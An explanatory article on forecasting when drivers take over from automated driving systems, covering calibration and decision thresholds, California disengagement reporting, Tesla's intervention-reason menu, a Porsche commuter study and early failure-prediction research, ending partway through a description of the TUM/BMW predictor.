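# Predicting when a human will take over from an automated system, and how far such predictions can be trusted

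## What is being predicted, and what calibration means

Takeover prediction means estimating when a person will assume control from an automated system. Engineers build such forecasts for cars with driver assistance, robotaxis with remote helpers, robot arms, and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer. All of these systems rely on a human fallback, a person who handles what the system cannot. A forecast could help the system alert that person a few seconds sooner or avoid a needless alarm. The output is usually a probability, such as a 10% chance of a takeover in the next three seconds. Its usefulness depends on which event counts as a takeover and on whether the forecast is calibrated, meaning that a takeover follows about one in ten of the moments given a 10% chance.

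### One drive, three questions

A driver is travelling on a main road at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with an assistance system steering and holding the speed. The car ahead is 24 metres away and has slowed to 14 m/s. The time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, or 24/6 = 4 seconds, and the system has not begun to slow the driver's car. The driver presses the brake. The system switches off a moment later, and the margin keeps shrinking for another second or so before it recovers.

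The speeds and distances are made up, but the sequence is common. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 clips of takeovers by 364 drivers in everyday traffic. In the subset they analysed, where drivers braked or steered, they began before the system switched off in 65.6% of cases, with a median head start of 0.08 seconds. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. This delay can occur because braking takes time to build up. If the car ahead holds its speed, time to collision starts to rise only once the driver brakes harder than the closing speed squared divided by the gap, which in this example is 36/24 = 1.5 m/s².

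This drive illustrates most of the terms. A *takeover* occurs when the driver assumes control. Here it came without a *takeover request*, a signal from the system for the person to take control. The *disengagement* is the recorded switch from automated to manual control, which in this case came after the driver's foot moved. *Intervention* is a broader term for any human step that stops, corrects or replaces what a system is doing. *Detection* means recognizing the takeover from the driver's action, such as the movement of the brake pedal. *Anticipation* means forecasting it before the driver acts, and the *lead time* is how long before the takeover a correct warning arrives. *Takeover time* runs from a request until the person is in control, so this drive has none.

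Suppose a predictor is running just before the driver moves. One possible target is whether the driver *will* take over. Here the driver does, and the vehicle's log later confirms it, though imperfectly, because the log records that the system disengaged but not why. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from everyday drives, uses this target. The task is to predict from five seconds of data whether the driver will take back control within the next three.

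Whether the situation *needs* a takeover is a harder question, because the answer depends on what would have happened if the driver had not braked. Steady braking of 0.75 m/s² would avoid contact here if the car ahead holds its speed, and the system may have been about to brake that mildly itself. Or it may not have been tracking the car ahead properly. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 cases of rapid closing by hand, and in 97 of them the video showed a car that was missing, late or inconsistent in the logged signals. They state that their data cannot establish how these conflicts would have developed with the assistance left on.

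Researchers use stand-ins for whether a takeover was needed, and each has a weakness. About 60% of the clips show the driver turning, changing lanes, or stopping for a light or sign. A good model of drivers should forecast those takeovers, but most of them seem to call for no alarm. Some may still be needed, since the driver has to stop at a red light if the system cannot. Wang and Zhou screened 5,781 takeovers for warning signs such as small margins and hard braking, and reviewed 749 safety-critical cases. But hard braking is the driver's own reaction, so the set could include nervous drivers who didn't need to act. In *TriDrive*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) identified events from the vehicle's signals and separately had people label whether a moment warranted a warning. Their motivating example is a glance at a phone at a red light, which may be harmless until the light turns green.

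A prediction can also be about whether the driver would take over in time, as happened in the drive. Among recorded takeovers that began while the car was still closing on the one ahead, Wang and Zhou estimate that about three-quarters resolved within five seconds, meaning that the time to collision returned to its earlier level or the car stopped gaining. However, their clips centre on disengagements, so they would mostly miss drivers who should have braked and never did. Simulator studies can assess timeliness more directly. In *Driver-Net* (2025), two experts watched cabin video of 30 drivers and gave their opinion of the driver's state, marking each clip "ready" or "not ready" with respect to a takeover request about two seconds earlier. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) instead scores 466 simulated takeovers on what followed,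 using reaction times and both measured and self-reported quality.

Whether a takeover is coming, whether it is needed and whether it would be in time are separate questions, and changing one fact about the drive can make their answers differ. If the system was about to brake and the driver was merely cautious, the takeover was coming and easily in time, but it wasn't needed. If the driver is reading a message while the system has lost track of the car ahead, a takeover is needed but isn't coming, and if it does come it may be too late. If a watchful driver gives the system one more second, a takeover may be needed and isn't coming yet, but the driver can still manage the situation.

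Which of these matters most depends on who has to watch the road. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a one-page chart from the US road-safety regulator, describes Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor". The driver must watch the road throughout and respond when needed, even without a request. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4, within limited service areas, nobody in the car needs to watch or respond. The system's design assigns these roles, but people may not fill them. Under ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), a driver who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. Predicting a takeover at Level 2 therefore mostly means predicting when the driver will take over without being asked. At Level 3 the system determines when the request is made, so the chance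 of a timely response matters much more.

### Calibration, with ten predictions

A predictor is calibrated when its probabilities agree with how often the event happens. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the condition for a robot's confidence that it will complete a task. For takeovers it reads:

P(takeover | predicted probability = p) = p, for every p.

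We can check calibration by grouping predictions with similar values, then comparing each group's average probability with the share of its moments that ended in a takeover. A *reliability diagram* plots the predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis. A calibrated predictor's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean the predictor overstates the chance of a takeover.

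The *expected calibration error* (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number, the average gap between prediction and frequency, with each group weighted by its size. The *Brier score* is calculated without grouping, as the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a takeover and 0 otherwise. Lower is better for both.

If two of ten moments of assisted driving end in a takeover, the base rate is 20%. A predictor assigns a takeover probability of 0.8 to four of these moments, including both that end in a takeover, and 0.1 to the other six.

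- In the group at 0.8, half the moments ended in a takeover, a gap of 0.3. In the group at 0.1, none did, a gap of 0.1. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.18.
- The two takeovers contribute (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 each to the Brier score, the two false alarms 0.64 each, and the six quiet moments 0.01 each. The total is 1.42, and the score 0.142.

Ten predictions are far too few to judge calibration. Even if the true probability of a takeover were 0.8 in each of four cases, two or fewer takeovers would occur about 18% of the time.

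A predictor that gives 0.2 to every moment has an ECE of zero, because takeovers occur in exactly 0.2 of those moments. It is still useless, because it cannot tell one moment from another. Its Brier score is 0.16, worse than the miscalibrated predictor's 0.142. The Brier score is the sum of two parts, which *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) calls calibration loss and refinement loss. For the miscalibrated predictor, calibration loss is 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.042. The remaining 0.1 is refinement loss, which comes from mixing takeovers with quiet moments in the group at 0.8. Changing its predictions from 0.8 to 0.5 and from 0.1 to 0 would remove the calibration loss but leave the refinement loss unchanged.

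That replacement is *recalibration*, and with enough held-out data it can work very well. *When to Act* (Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle, 2026) studied a model for an assistive device that predicts which of 21 actions a user is about to begin. The model's top guess was right 40% of the time, but its confidence in that guess was far too high, with an ECE of 0.403. Fitting a non-decreasing curve from the model's confidence to its observed hit rate reduced the ECE to 0.039 and barely changed accuracy. Some models are better calibrated from the start. The one in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) had a calibration error below 10% before any correction.

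### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

Many evaluations of takeover prediction measure ranking, meaning whether the moments before takeovers score higher than other moments. Evaluators choose a threshold and flag every moment that scores above it. *Precision* is the share of flagged moments that end in a takeover, and *recall* is the share of takeovers that are flagged. With a threshold of 0.5, the first predictor flags four moments and catches both takeovers, so its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. Lowering the threshold step by step traces a curve of precision against recall, and the area under it is the AUPRC. A predictor with no information has an AUPRC of about the base rate, so an AUPRC is hard to interpret without knowing that rate. In BATON, the base rate is 0.120 for one version of the takeover task and 0.035 for a stricter one.

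AUPRC depends only on the order of the scores. A fourth predictor that gave 0.04 to the two takeovers and 0.01 to everything else would therefore have a perfect AUPRC, even though its probabilities are badly wrong.

| Predictor | Probabilities for the ten moments | ECE | Brier score | AUPRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.8 for four, 0.1 for six | 0.18 | 0.142 | 0.5 |
| Original, recalibrated | 0.5 for four, 0 for six | 0 | 0.100 | 0.5 |
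| Always the base rate | 0.2 for all ten | 0 | 0.160 | 0.2 |
| Perfect order, wrong values | 0.04 for two, 0.01 for eight | 0.20 | 0.184 | 1.0 |

The perfect ranker has the worst Brier score of the four. This can also happen in practice, because ordinary training choices can distort probabilities without changing their order. Takeovers are rare, so modellers often give them more weight in training. The tree-based models of Wang and colleagues in BATON use a weight capped at 10. A weight of 10 multiplies the odds a model learns by roughly ten, so a true probability of 5% becomes a prediction of about 34%. None of the benchmark's headline scores would reflect this distortion.

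### When a warning is worth its cost

Ranking is enough when staff can check only a limited number of vehicles, since they should check the highest-scoring ones. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends ranking measures when a shared budget makes decisions depend on one another. But each warning inside a single car is a separate decision, so the probability itself matters.

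Let C_false be the cost of a needless warning, C_miss the cost of a missed one, and p the probability that this moment calls for a warning. Correct decisions cost nothing. Warning then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and staying silent costs p × C_miss. Warning is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss, which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

*Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule for yes-or-no decisions in general. If a miss is seven times as bad as a needless warning, the threshold is 1/8, or 12.5%. Needless warnings do some harm because warnings can annoy drivers. In Wang and colleagues' road trial of TriDrive, 14 drivers found its warnings more appropriate and timely than those of an existing monitoring system, but also more annoying.

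If only the two takeovers deserved a warning, then at the 12.5% threshold the original predictor warns at four of the ten moments, twice needlessly, for a total penalty of 2. The base-rate predictor warns at all ten, for a penalty of 8. The perfect ranker never gives a probability above 0.04, so it never warns and misses both takeovers, for a penalty of 14. With corrected probabilities, its penalty would have been zero.

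The rule links back to the scores. Schneider and colleagues show that the Brier score amounts to averaging the cost of this rule over every possible cost ratio, all weighted equally. That is an odd weighting for collisions, since it gives as much room to cases where a needless alarm is worse than a miss. Still, it is an average of real decision costs, and they prove that ECE does not order predictors by decision cost under any weighting. Plain accuracy fits only the case where both errors cost the same. (More than half of the binary-classification papers at two large 2024 conferences relied on it anyway, according to *A Consequentialist Critique*.)

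*CoSel* (2026), a driving system that can combine a car's own detections with those of roadside sensors, gave miscalibrated estimates of the risk that a planned path would hit something. With roadside detections included, a predicted risk of 0.35 corresponded to an observed frequency of 0.24, and a predicted risk of 0.75 to 0.57. A limit set at 0.3 therefore acted like one at about 0.2, which makes the car more cautious than its designers chose. The system also underestimated some risks. Of the paths with a predicted risk of zero, 2.9% ended in contact (7.1% when the car used only its own detections), and no threshold above zero would catch these. The overall calibration error was around 0.07 in both settings, but that average doesn't reveal the problem.

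According to Gaus and colleagues, if a system acts only when its confidence is above τ, and its confidence in that region is off by at most ε, then it is right at least τ − ε of the time when it acts. Here ε bounds the error in every group above the threshold, but their ECE of 0.039 is an average, so it cannot simply be used as ε.

An engineer who needs only a single fixed threshold does not need scores that are calibrated across the whole range. The engineer can try out thresholds on past drives and keep the one whose errors do the least harm. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) accepts this, since with a fixed threshold it is enough to know which side a case falls on. Calibration becomes useful when the base rate changes, or when the relative harm of missed takeovers and false alarms changes, as it presumably does between a motorway and a school street. With a calibrated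 predictor, the engineer can then work out where to move the threshold without repeating the search on new data.

Calibration also does not help if the predictor forecasts the wrong event. In the rule, p is the probability that a takeover is needed and will not happen without a warning. In the drive above, once the driver's foot is moving towards the brake, the probability that the driver *will* take over is close to 1, so a warning adds almost nothing. A predictor trained on takeovers would still give that moment one of its highest scores, however well calibrated it was. The threshold also depends on whether a warned driver can take over in time. If the driver does so with probability r, a warning prevents only that share of the misses, and the threshold becomes C_false / (C_false + r × C_miss). If a miss is seven times as bad as a needless warning, a fall in r from 1 to 1/7 raises the threshold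 from 12.5% to 50%.

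## What a recorded takeover shows: California's reports and Tesla's intervention menu

A predictor learns from records of past takeovers, so gaps in those records limit what it can learn. For years the best-known public records came from California, where companies testing self-driving cars had to report when a safety driver took control. Tesla has a much larger private collection, and for about seven months in 2026 it required drivers to give a reason each time they took over. Neither source directly shows how many takeovers were needed.

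### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, California required companies with permits to test autonomous vehicles to file a disengagement report every year. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the results, including the miles driven and the place and circumstances of each disengagement. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) summarizes the last full set, which covers more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025. Companies did not have to include simulation, private roads, testing in other states, systems below Level 3, or anything they did under a deployment permit, which covers vehicles that have moved beyond testing.

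Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, gives the mileage of three large testers and Nuro's count of 244 disengagements. With counts of 174 for Waymo and 20 for Zoox, the comparison looks like this:

| Company | Test miles, 2025 | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | 3,346,708 | 174 | about 19,200 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | about 60,700 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | about 650 |

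On these figures, Zoox drove about three times as far per disengagement as Waymo and more than ninety times as far as Nuro. Chance doesn't explain the gap between Zoox and Waymo, since Zoox would have had about 63 disengagements at Waymo's rate. Better driving is only one possible explanation, and the California DMV describes the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

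The companies may not have been counting the same thing. The Robot Report, a trade publication, noted in its coverage of the 2023 figures that each company decides for itself what a disengagement is. The state has also described the event in two ways. Its February 2026 announcement refers to a safety driver taking control because of a technology failure "or other concern". Its later explanation of the new rules says the old requirement covered any deactivation of autonomous mode, including routine ones. Switching to manual to park at the depot clearly counts under the second description but arguably not under the first.

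Miles on wide suburban roads are also not equivalent to miles in a city centre, and a company trying out new software should expect more trouble than one repeating a familiar route. The exemption for deployment permits makes comparison harder still, because when a company moves its most reliable operations out of testing, those miles disappear from its report, and the remaining miles may be its hardest.

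People initiated about 86% of the disengagements in the 2022 and 2023 reports, some of them out of caution. Most of the count therefore reflects decisions by safety drivers, who presumably follow company instructions about when to step in. Even with identical cars, a company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, so ranking companies by this number would reward waiting.

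Comparing a company with its own past avoids some of these difficulties. Nuro's disengagement rate roughly tripled, from 103 in 210,544 miles in 2024 to 244 in 157,561 miles in 2025. Consumer Watchdog took this as a bad sign for the robotaxi that Nuro is developing with Uber and Lucid. Worse software could explain the increase, but a company preparing a new service might also send its cars onto harder streets with more cautious drivers, and we can't tell from the totals which of these causes was responsible.

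### What California counts now

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules, adopted on 28 April 2026, that replace disengagement reporting. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the change was made because disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Commenters on the draft rules had asked for a narrower measure, partly to avoid the burden of reporting routine deactivations.

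The narrower measure is the "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines it as a malfunction, in the driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The definition includes situations in which the system's performance is degraded. When a test driver is on board, the company reports the failure only if the driver took over in response to it, so a takeover out of caution no longer counts.

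Companies must report other events as well. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions collisions and immobilized vehicles, though the exact duties depend on the permit. The DMV's February list of proposed measures also included hard braking during tests on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. Braking counts if the car decelerates at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s of speed. Half a second at exactly 5 m/s² removes only 2.5 m/s, so the braking has to be slightly harder or longer than the minimum. Anyone with the vehicle's log can apply this rule without knowing why the car braked.

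The system-failure measure does depend on why the driver took over. Suppose a test car's sensors and computers are working, but the software steers it into a gap that is too small, and the safety driver takes over. It isn't obvious whether this error is a "malfunction". The wording about degraded performance might cover it, and two companies could reasonably disagree. Some of the old ambiguity therefore remains, though it now affects fewer events.

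The new reports should come closer to recording takeovers that were needed. But a model that predicts when drivers *will* take over also has to learn from cautious takeovers, which the public record no longer includes.

### Tesla asks its drivers why

California's reports did not cover takeovers by Tesla's customers, because the company's driver assistance software, FSD (Supervised), requires the driver to watch the road at all times and is therefore below Level 3. But Tesla does collect data on these takeovers, and in 2026 it tried to get a reason for each one.

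Since 2023, Tesla drivers had been able to send a voice message after a takeover. An on-screen prompt also asked why they had stepped in, but it disappeared after a few seconds if they ignored it. According to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’*, an update in late April 2026 kept the prompt on the screen until the driver chose an option or recorded a message. Tesla had nearly half a million active subscribers at the time. Even crude labels from that many people could be valuable, because they might distinguish takeovers caused by a wrong turn from those caused by a near collision.

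Tesla kept changing the categories. The first version offered Preference, Comfort, Critical and Other. After users complained that they had no good way to report a bad route, Tesla replaced Other with Navigation. By November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026), the options were Parking, Navigation, Critical and Other. If that list is right, Tesla had dropped Preference, the option that most clearly marked a takeover as unnecessary. A driver who took over just to go faster would then have pressed a different button in November than in May.

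The menu also had no dismiss button. Electrek found that tapping the microphone button twice cleared it by sending an empty voice note, and several drivers told its writer that they just pressed any option. Teslarati describes many owners as so annoyed that they always answered "Critical". These are anecdotes, and nobody outside Tesla knows how common that habit was. Always answering "Critical" would distort the data more than answering at random, because it would inflate the category meant to contain the dangerous cases. The menu appeared just after a takeover, so a driver who had narrowly avoided a crash had good reason to clear it without reading it.

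Tesla removed the menu in version 15 of FSD, which began to reach customers on 21 November 2026. It isn't clear whether the company was responding to complaints or no longer needed the answers.

*Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports that, in the notes for the same release, Tesla credits a new vision component with improving "the critical intervention rate by 25x". Tesla has not defined a critical intervention or given the baseline for the 25x figure. Its announcement used the same number for "better handling of safety critical cases", and one of its self-driving leads wrote that version 15 is 25 times safer than version 14 across the fleet. These claims differ, because an intervention rate can fall when the car drives better or when drivers step in less readily, and safety also depends on the cases in which nobody steps in.

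The menu itself could have affected such a figure. If 20 of 1,000 takeovers were truly critical, and drivers also pressed "Critical" to clear the screen after one in ten of the rest, the count of critical interventions would be 20 + 98 = 118. If the company then removed the menu and identified the 20 from vehicle data, the rate would improve almost sixfold with no change in the driving. There is no public evidence that Tesla calculated its figure this way, and it may well have used a better method, but outsiders can't rule this out without a definition.

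Earlier figures for Tesla were at least clearer about the comparison, because they specified the software versions and the type of road. In January 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, praised data that showed 724 highway miles per critical intervention on version 13.2, up from 85 on the 12.5 versions. The data came from drivers who contributed their own records (Fortune, 2025), but the figures don't show who chose to contribute or what each driver considered critical.

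### Porsche's commuters

Researchers at Porsche got more careful answers from far fewer people. In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) lent employees a car for a week of commuting and asked them to explain every intervention aloud to a mounted phone. The car's Level 1 assistance system controlled only the speed. It kept to speed limits, slowed for bends and followed the car ahead, but it did not react to red lights or give way to other traffic. The researchers dropped nine of the 26 participants for reasons including poor annotations and faulty loggers. The remaining 17 intervened 3,335 times in 4,334 km, or once every 1.7 minutes.

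With each driver weighted equally, 53.7% of the interventions were made out of personal preference. Another 27.7% dealt with traffic that the system was not designed to handle, and 12.3% corrected wrong information, such as a misread speed limit. The most common preference was about speed on a straight road, where drivers usually raised the set speed slightly above the legal limit. Roughly a fifth of all the interventions were adjustments of this kind with the control lever. The system stays in control during these adjustments, so a strict definition would not count them as takeovers.

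The exact shares probably don't apply to other cars. The participants already knew the system well, and the researchers had told them to step in whenever they felt the need. A system that stops at red lights would also remove some of the traffic cases. Still, the study shows that takeovers logged during ordinary commuting can be largely a matter of preference, and that preferences vary between drivers. Five of the 17 drivers accounted for more than half of the cases in which someone sped up early towards a higher limit, and two never set the speed above the limit. A predictor trained on such data would partly be learning the habits of individual drivers.

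In a later paper, *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) call an intervention *mandatory* if the system's design demands it and *voluntary* if the driver decides to step in. They want the car to learn only from voluntary interventions. Their algorithm changes the car's speed at places where a driver has intervened, so if it learned from braking at a red light, the car might slow down there the next time even if the light were green.

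The algorithm makes two corrections before it learns from an intervention. People react late, so it moves the start of the intervention back along the road by half the intervention's length, up to three seconds' travel. People also overreact, so it averages the driver's speed with the system's. In a test with 43 people in a moving simulator, the share of driving time with an intervention in effect fell from 55% to 23%. Everyone drove the ordinary system first, so practice may account for part of the drop.

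The system was designed to handle everything on the simulated route, so the researchers could treat every intervention as voluntary. But the car also learned from accidental interventions, which the affected drivers found irritating to undo. On a real road, a car would have to sort interventions before learning from them. Schwager and colleagues point to earlier work in which neural networks could tell mandatory interventions from voluntary ones, and they suggest learning only where a driver intervenes consistently over several trips.

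The correction for late reactions is relevant to takeover records in general. In the clips that Wang and Zhou collected, the disengagement often came after the driver had begun to act. A recorded takeover time can therefore lag the problem by both the time the driver took to react and the time between that reaction and the disengagement.

A "voluntary" intervention can still be necessary. In about 3% of the interventions in the commuting study, the driver was correcting for a vehicle ahead that the system had failed to detect. The system is designed to follow the car in front, so on a literal reading its design does not require the driver to step in, but these may include the most necessary interventions in the dataset. Conversely, the traffic cases include drivers switching the system back on after a long stop, which is not very urgent.

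### How many recorded takeovers were needed?

A simple formula shows why takeover counts are a poor guide to need. Let *n* be the probability that a given moment needs a takeover, *s* the share of those moments in which the driver does take over, and *u* the rate at which drivers take over when there is no need. Then

recorded takeovers = n·s + (1 − n)·u.

Suppose n is 0.1%, s is 0.9 and u is 0.5%. Out of a million moments, 1,000 need a takeover and drivers catch 900 of them. They also take over needlessly 4,995 times. The log therefore contains 5,895 takeovers, or about 0.59% of all moments. Only about 15% of those takeovers were needed.

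Now suppose the drivers grow used to the system and watch it less closely, so that s falls to 0.7 and u to 0.1%. Compare this with a real improvement in the software that halves the need for takeovers while the drivers behave as before:

| Per million moments | Starting point | Drivers relax | Software halves the need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takeover needed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Needed, and the driver takes over | 900 | 700 | 450 |
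| Needed, and nobody takes over | 100 | 300 | 50 |
| Needless takeovers | 4,995 | 999 | 4,998 |
| Recorded takeovers | 5,895 | 1,699 | 5,448 |

Recorded takeovers fall by 71% when the drivers relax, even though takeovers are needed just as often and the number of missed cases triples. Improving the software reduces recorded takeovers by less than 8%, and even perfect software would reduce them by only about 15%, because the needless ones would continue. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever needless takeovers greatly outnumber needed ones. The Porsche study suggests that they sometimes do.

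The same reasoning applies to Tesla's claim of a 25-fold fall, which would leave 4% of the original count. If needless reports of critical interventions had continued at their old rate, they could have made up at most 4% of the original count. That would be a surprisingly small share, given that some drivers answered the menu just to get rid of it. So if the figure is right, either Tesla filtered its data well, it did not rely on the menu, or needless reports fell along with the real ones. In the last case, the figure would overstate how much the driving improved.

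The total alone is not enough to determine n, s and u, because one equation can't determine three unknowns. Asking drivers why they took over helps to separate needed takeovers from needless ones, provided the drivers answer honestly and judged the situation correctly. It gives no information about missed cases, because a driver who does nothing never sees a menu. Crash figures such as Tesla's include some missed cases, but those in which luck prevented a crash appear in neither record.

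A perfectly calibrated predictor trained on the log in the first column would give an average probability of 0.59%, which is almost six times too high as an estimate of need. Dividing by a constant would not fix this, because s and u vary from moment to moment. This variation can also make the predictor rank moments in the wrong order of need.

Suppose a car ahead is slowing on a motorway, and there is a 2% chance that the driver needs to take over. If s is 90% and u is 0.1%, the probability of a takeover is 1.9%. At a roundabout that this driver likes to take faster than the system does, the chance that a takeover is needed is only 0.1%, but u is 5%, so the probability of a takeover is 5.1%. An accurate predictor of takeovers will rank the roundabout above the motorway, even though a takeover is twenty times less likely to be needed there.

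### Simulating what would have happened

Once the driver has taken over, nobody can observe what the system would have done. A driver who answers "Critical" is giving an opinion about what would have happened, and a nervous driver may sincerely give that answer even if the car was just about to brake. We can see how the system would have handled a situation only when the driver doesn't intervene, and drivers mostly leave it alone when things seem to be going well.

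The usual remedy is counterfactual simulation. Engineers load the recorded scene into a simulator, start shortly before the takeover, and let the driving software continue without the driver's action. If the simulated car hits something or comes too close to it, they label the takeover necessary.

Whether a takeover was necessary can depend on a small difference in when the system would have braked. In the drive at the start of the previous section, the car was 24 metres behind a slower one and closing at 6 m/s. Suppose the system would have braked at 1.5 m/s² after a delay of t seconds, while the car ahead held its speed. The gap would have shrunk by 6t metres during the delay and by another 6²/(2 × 1.5) = 12 metres during braking. The car would have avoided contact only if 6t + 12 was less than 24, so the takeover was unnecessary if the delay would have been under two seconds and prevented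 a collision if it would have been longer.

If the engineers think that any delay between one and three seconds is equally likely, half of the simulated runs end in contact. They should then label the case as a 50% probability of need, because a plain yes or no would hide the uncertainty. If they widen the range to between zero and three seconds, the probability drops to a third. The manufacturer can avoid much of this guesswork by running its actual software. Outside researchers usually can't, and the collection that Wang and Zhou studied covers 99 vehicle models. They instead fitted a model of how people brake, based on the speed, the spacing and how quickly the car ahead appears to grow. Drivers were more likely to disengage the system when the car ahead appeared to grow faster than would be expected with a human driving. That helps to explain why drivers step in, but it doesn't show what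 the system would have done next.

To run the real software, the simulator has to generate new camera images once the simulated car leaves the real car's path, because the recorded images no longer show what its cameras would capture. It also has to simulate other road users. Replaying their recorded movements is often reasonable for a car in front, whose driver mostly isn't responding to traffic behind. It works badly for a merging driver or a pedestrian, who might have stopped on seeing that the simulated car wasn't slowing down.

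Some simulators give the software an accurate list of the surrounding objects instead of camera images. This takes less computing, but it can remove the fault that made the takeover necessary. In some of Wang and Zhou's clips, for example, the system may not have been tracking the car ahead properly. A simulator that supplied that car's correct position could show the system braking in time, and the takeover would wrongly count as unnecessary.

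Checking the simulator is also hard. Engineers should start it at moments when nobody took over and compare the result with what really happened. But the system handled most of those moments well, so good agreement there is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate in difficult ones. For the few scenes simple enough to rebuild on a test track, engineers can run a stronger check by using a soft dummy vehicle and letting the system continue without a takeover.

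## Learning from test-drive failures: the Munich and BMW predictor

Engineers can simulate what would have happened without a takeover, but doing so for thousands of cases takes a lot of work. Around 2020, researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and the carmaker BMW took a simpler approach, counting every disengagement on BMW's test drives as a failure of the car and training a model to recognise the seconds leading up to one. TUM's press release *New early warning system for self-driving cars* (2021) reported that the system could warn of critical situations up to seven seconds ahead with over 85% accuracy. That figure is easy to misread because half of the clips in the researchers' data ended in a disengagement, while very few ten-second stretches of ordinary driving do.

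### Two forerunners

Two earlier teams had also tried to predict when a driving system would get into trouble. They differed mainly in what they counted as trouble.

Because Tesla's Autopilot gave drivers very little information about its own uncertainty, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Arguing Machines*, trained a neural network to check its steering. The network predicted the steering angle from video of the road ahead, and was trained on 420 hours of Autopilot driving from 16 cars. The researchers treated a large difference between the network's angle and Autopilot's as a sign of trouble. To measure it, they limited both angles to between −10° and 10°, rescaled them to run from −1 to 1, and added up the differences over one second of video, or 30 frames. A total above 10 counted as a disagreement, which means an average gap of more than about 3.3° over that second.

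The network had learned from Autopilot's own steering, so a disagreement roughly means that Autopilot is steering differently than it usually does in similar-looking scenes, not that either one is right. The team also tested the idea on photographs, with two image classifiers that disagreed on 23% of the pictures. If a person who never makes mistakes had settled those cases, the main classifier's error rate would have fallen from 8.0% to 2.8%. Giving that person the same number of randomly chosen pictures would have reduced it only to 6.2%.

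For driving, the labels came from 6,500 disengagements, some started by the driver and some by Autopilot. The stretch from five seconds before each one to one second after it counted as positive, and the rest of the driving as negative. The researchers drew test windows evenly from both kinds, and the disagreement measure put 90.4% of them in the right class. (The abstract instead describes 90.4% as the share of disengagements caught among those that annotators had judged challenging, which is a different quantity.)

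Part of that score may reflect detection rather than prediction, because the last second of each positive stretch falls after the switch, when the driver is already steering. The even sampling matters more, because positive stretches made up half of the test windows but only about 2.6% of the driving, at about 15 disengagements an hour.

Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, needed no disengagements because a person drove the car the whole time. They trained a model to predict the driver's speed and steering angle from video, and compared its output with what the driver did. They labelled a moment "hazardous" if the model's speed or steering differed from the driver's by more than a set amount at any point in the next two seconds. The strictest threshold was 2 km/h or 5°, and the loosest was 5 km/h or 10°. They then trained another network to predict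 the label.

The team divided about 150,000 Swiss driving sequences into three equal parts, one to train the driving model, one to train the failure predictor and one to test both. A model makes fewer errors on its training data than on new data, so a failure predictor trained on the same sequences as the driving model would have learned to underestimate how often that model fails.

The test used the failure predictor to select which quarter of the driving to hand to a person. Compared with handing over at regular intervals, this gave a "safety gain" of 154% under the loosest definition of failure and 19% under the strictest. The gain presumably compares how many failures remain, in which case regular handovers leave 75% of them, while handovers based on the predictor leave about 30% under the loosest definition and 63% under the strictest.

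Labels of this kind are easy to collect, since every moment of human driving supplies one, and they don't depend on how cautious a safety driver is. But departing from the driver's choice isn't necessarily a mistake, and going straight where the driver turned left may not be dangerous. The driving model had no route to follow, so it had no information about whether the driver meant to turn at an intersection, and intersections were among the places where it "failed" most often.

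### How the Munich predictor worked

The BMW recordings contained real takeovers of a prototype that was driving itself in city traffic. In October 2020, Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, used three months of them to train a model on the car's motion and the number of objects it detected. In December, Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion of State and Camera Information*, combined a motion model with a camera model. The lead author's doctoral thesis, Kuhn (2022), *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, sets out the method in detail:

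1. BMW's development cars drove on city streets and motorways around Munich with a safety driver at the wheel. The researchers cut out the ten seconds before each disengagement and labelled the clip a failure. They included manual disengagements as well as automatic ones, in which the car's safety system returned control to the driver.
2. They drew an equal number of ten-second clips at random from undisturbed driving and labelled these successes.
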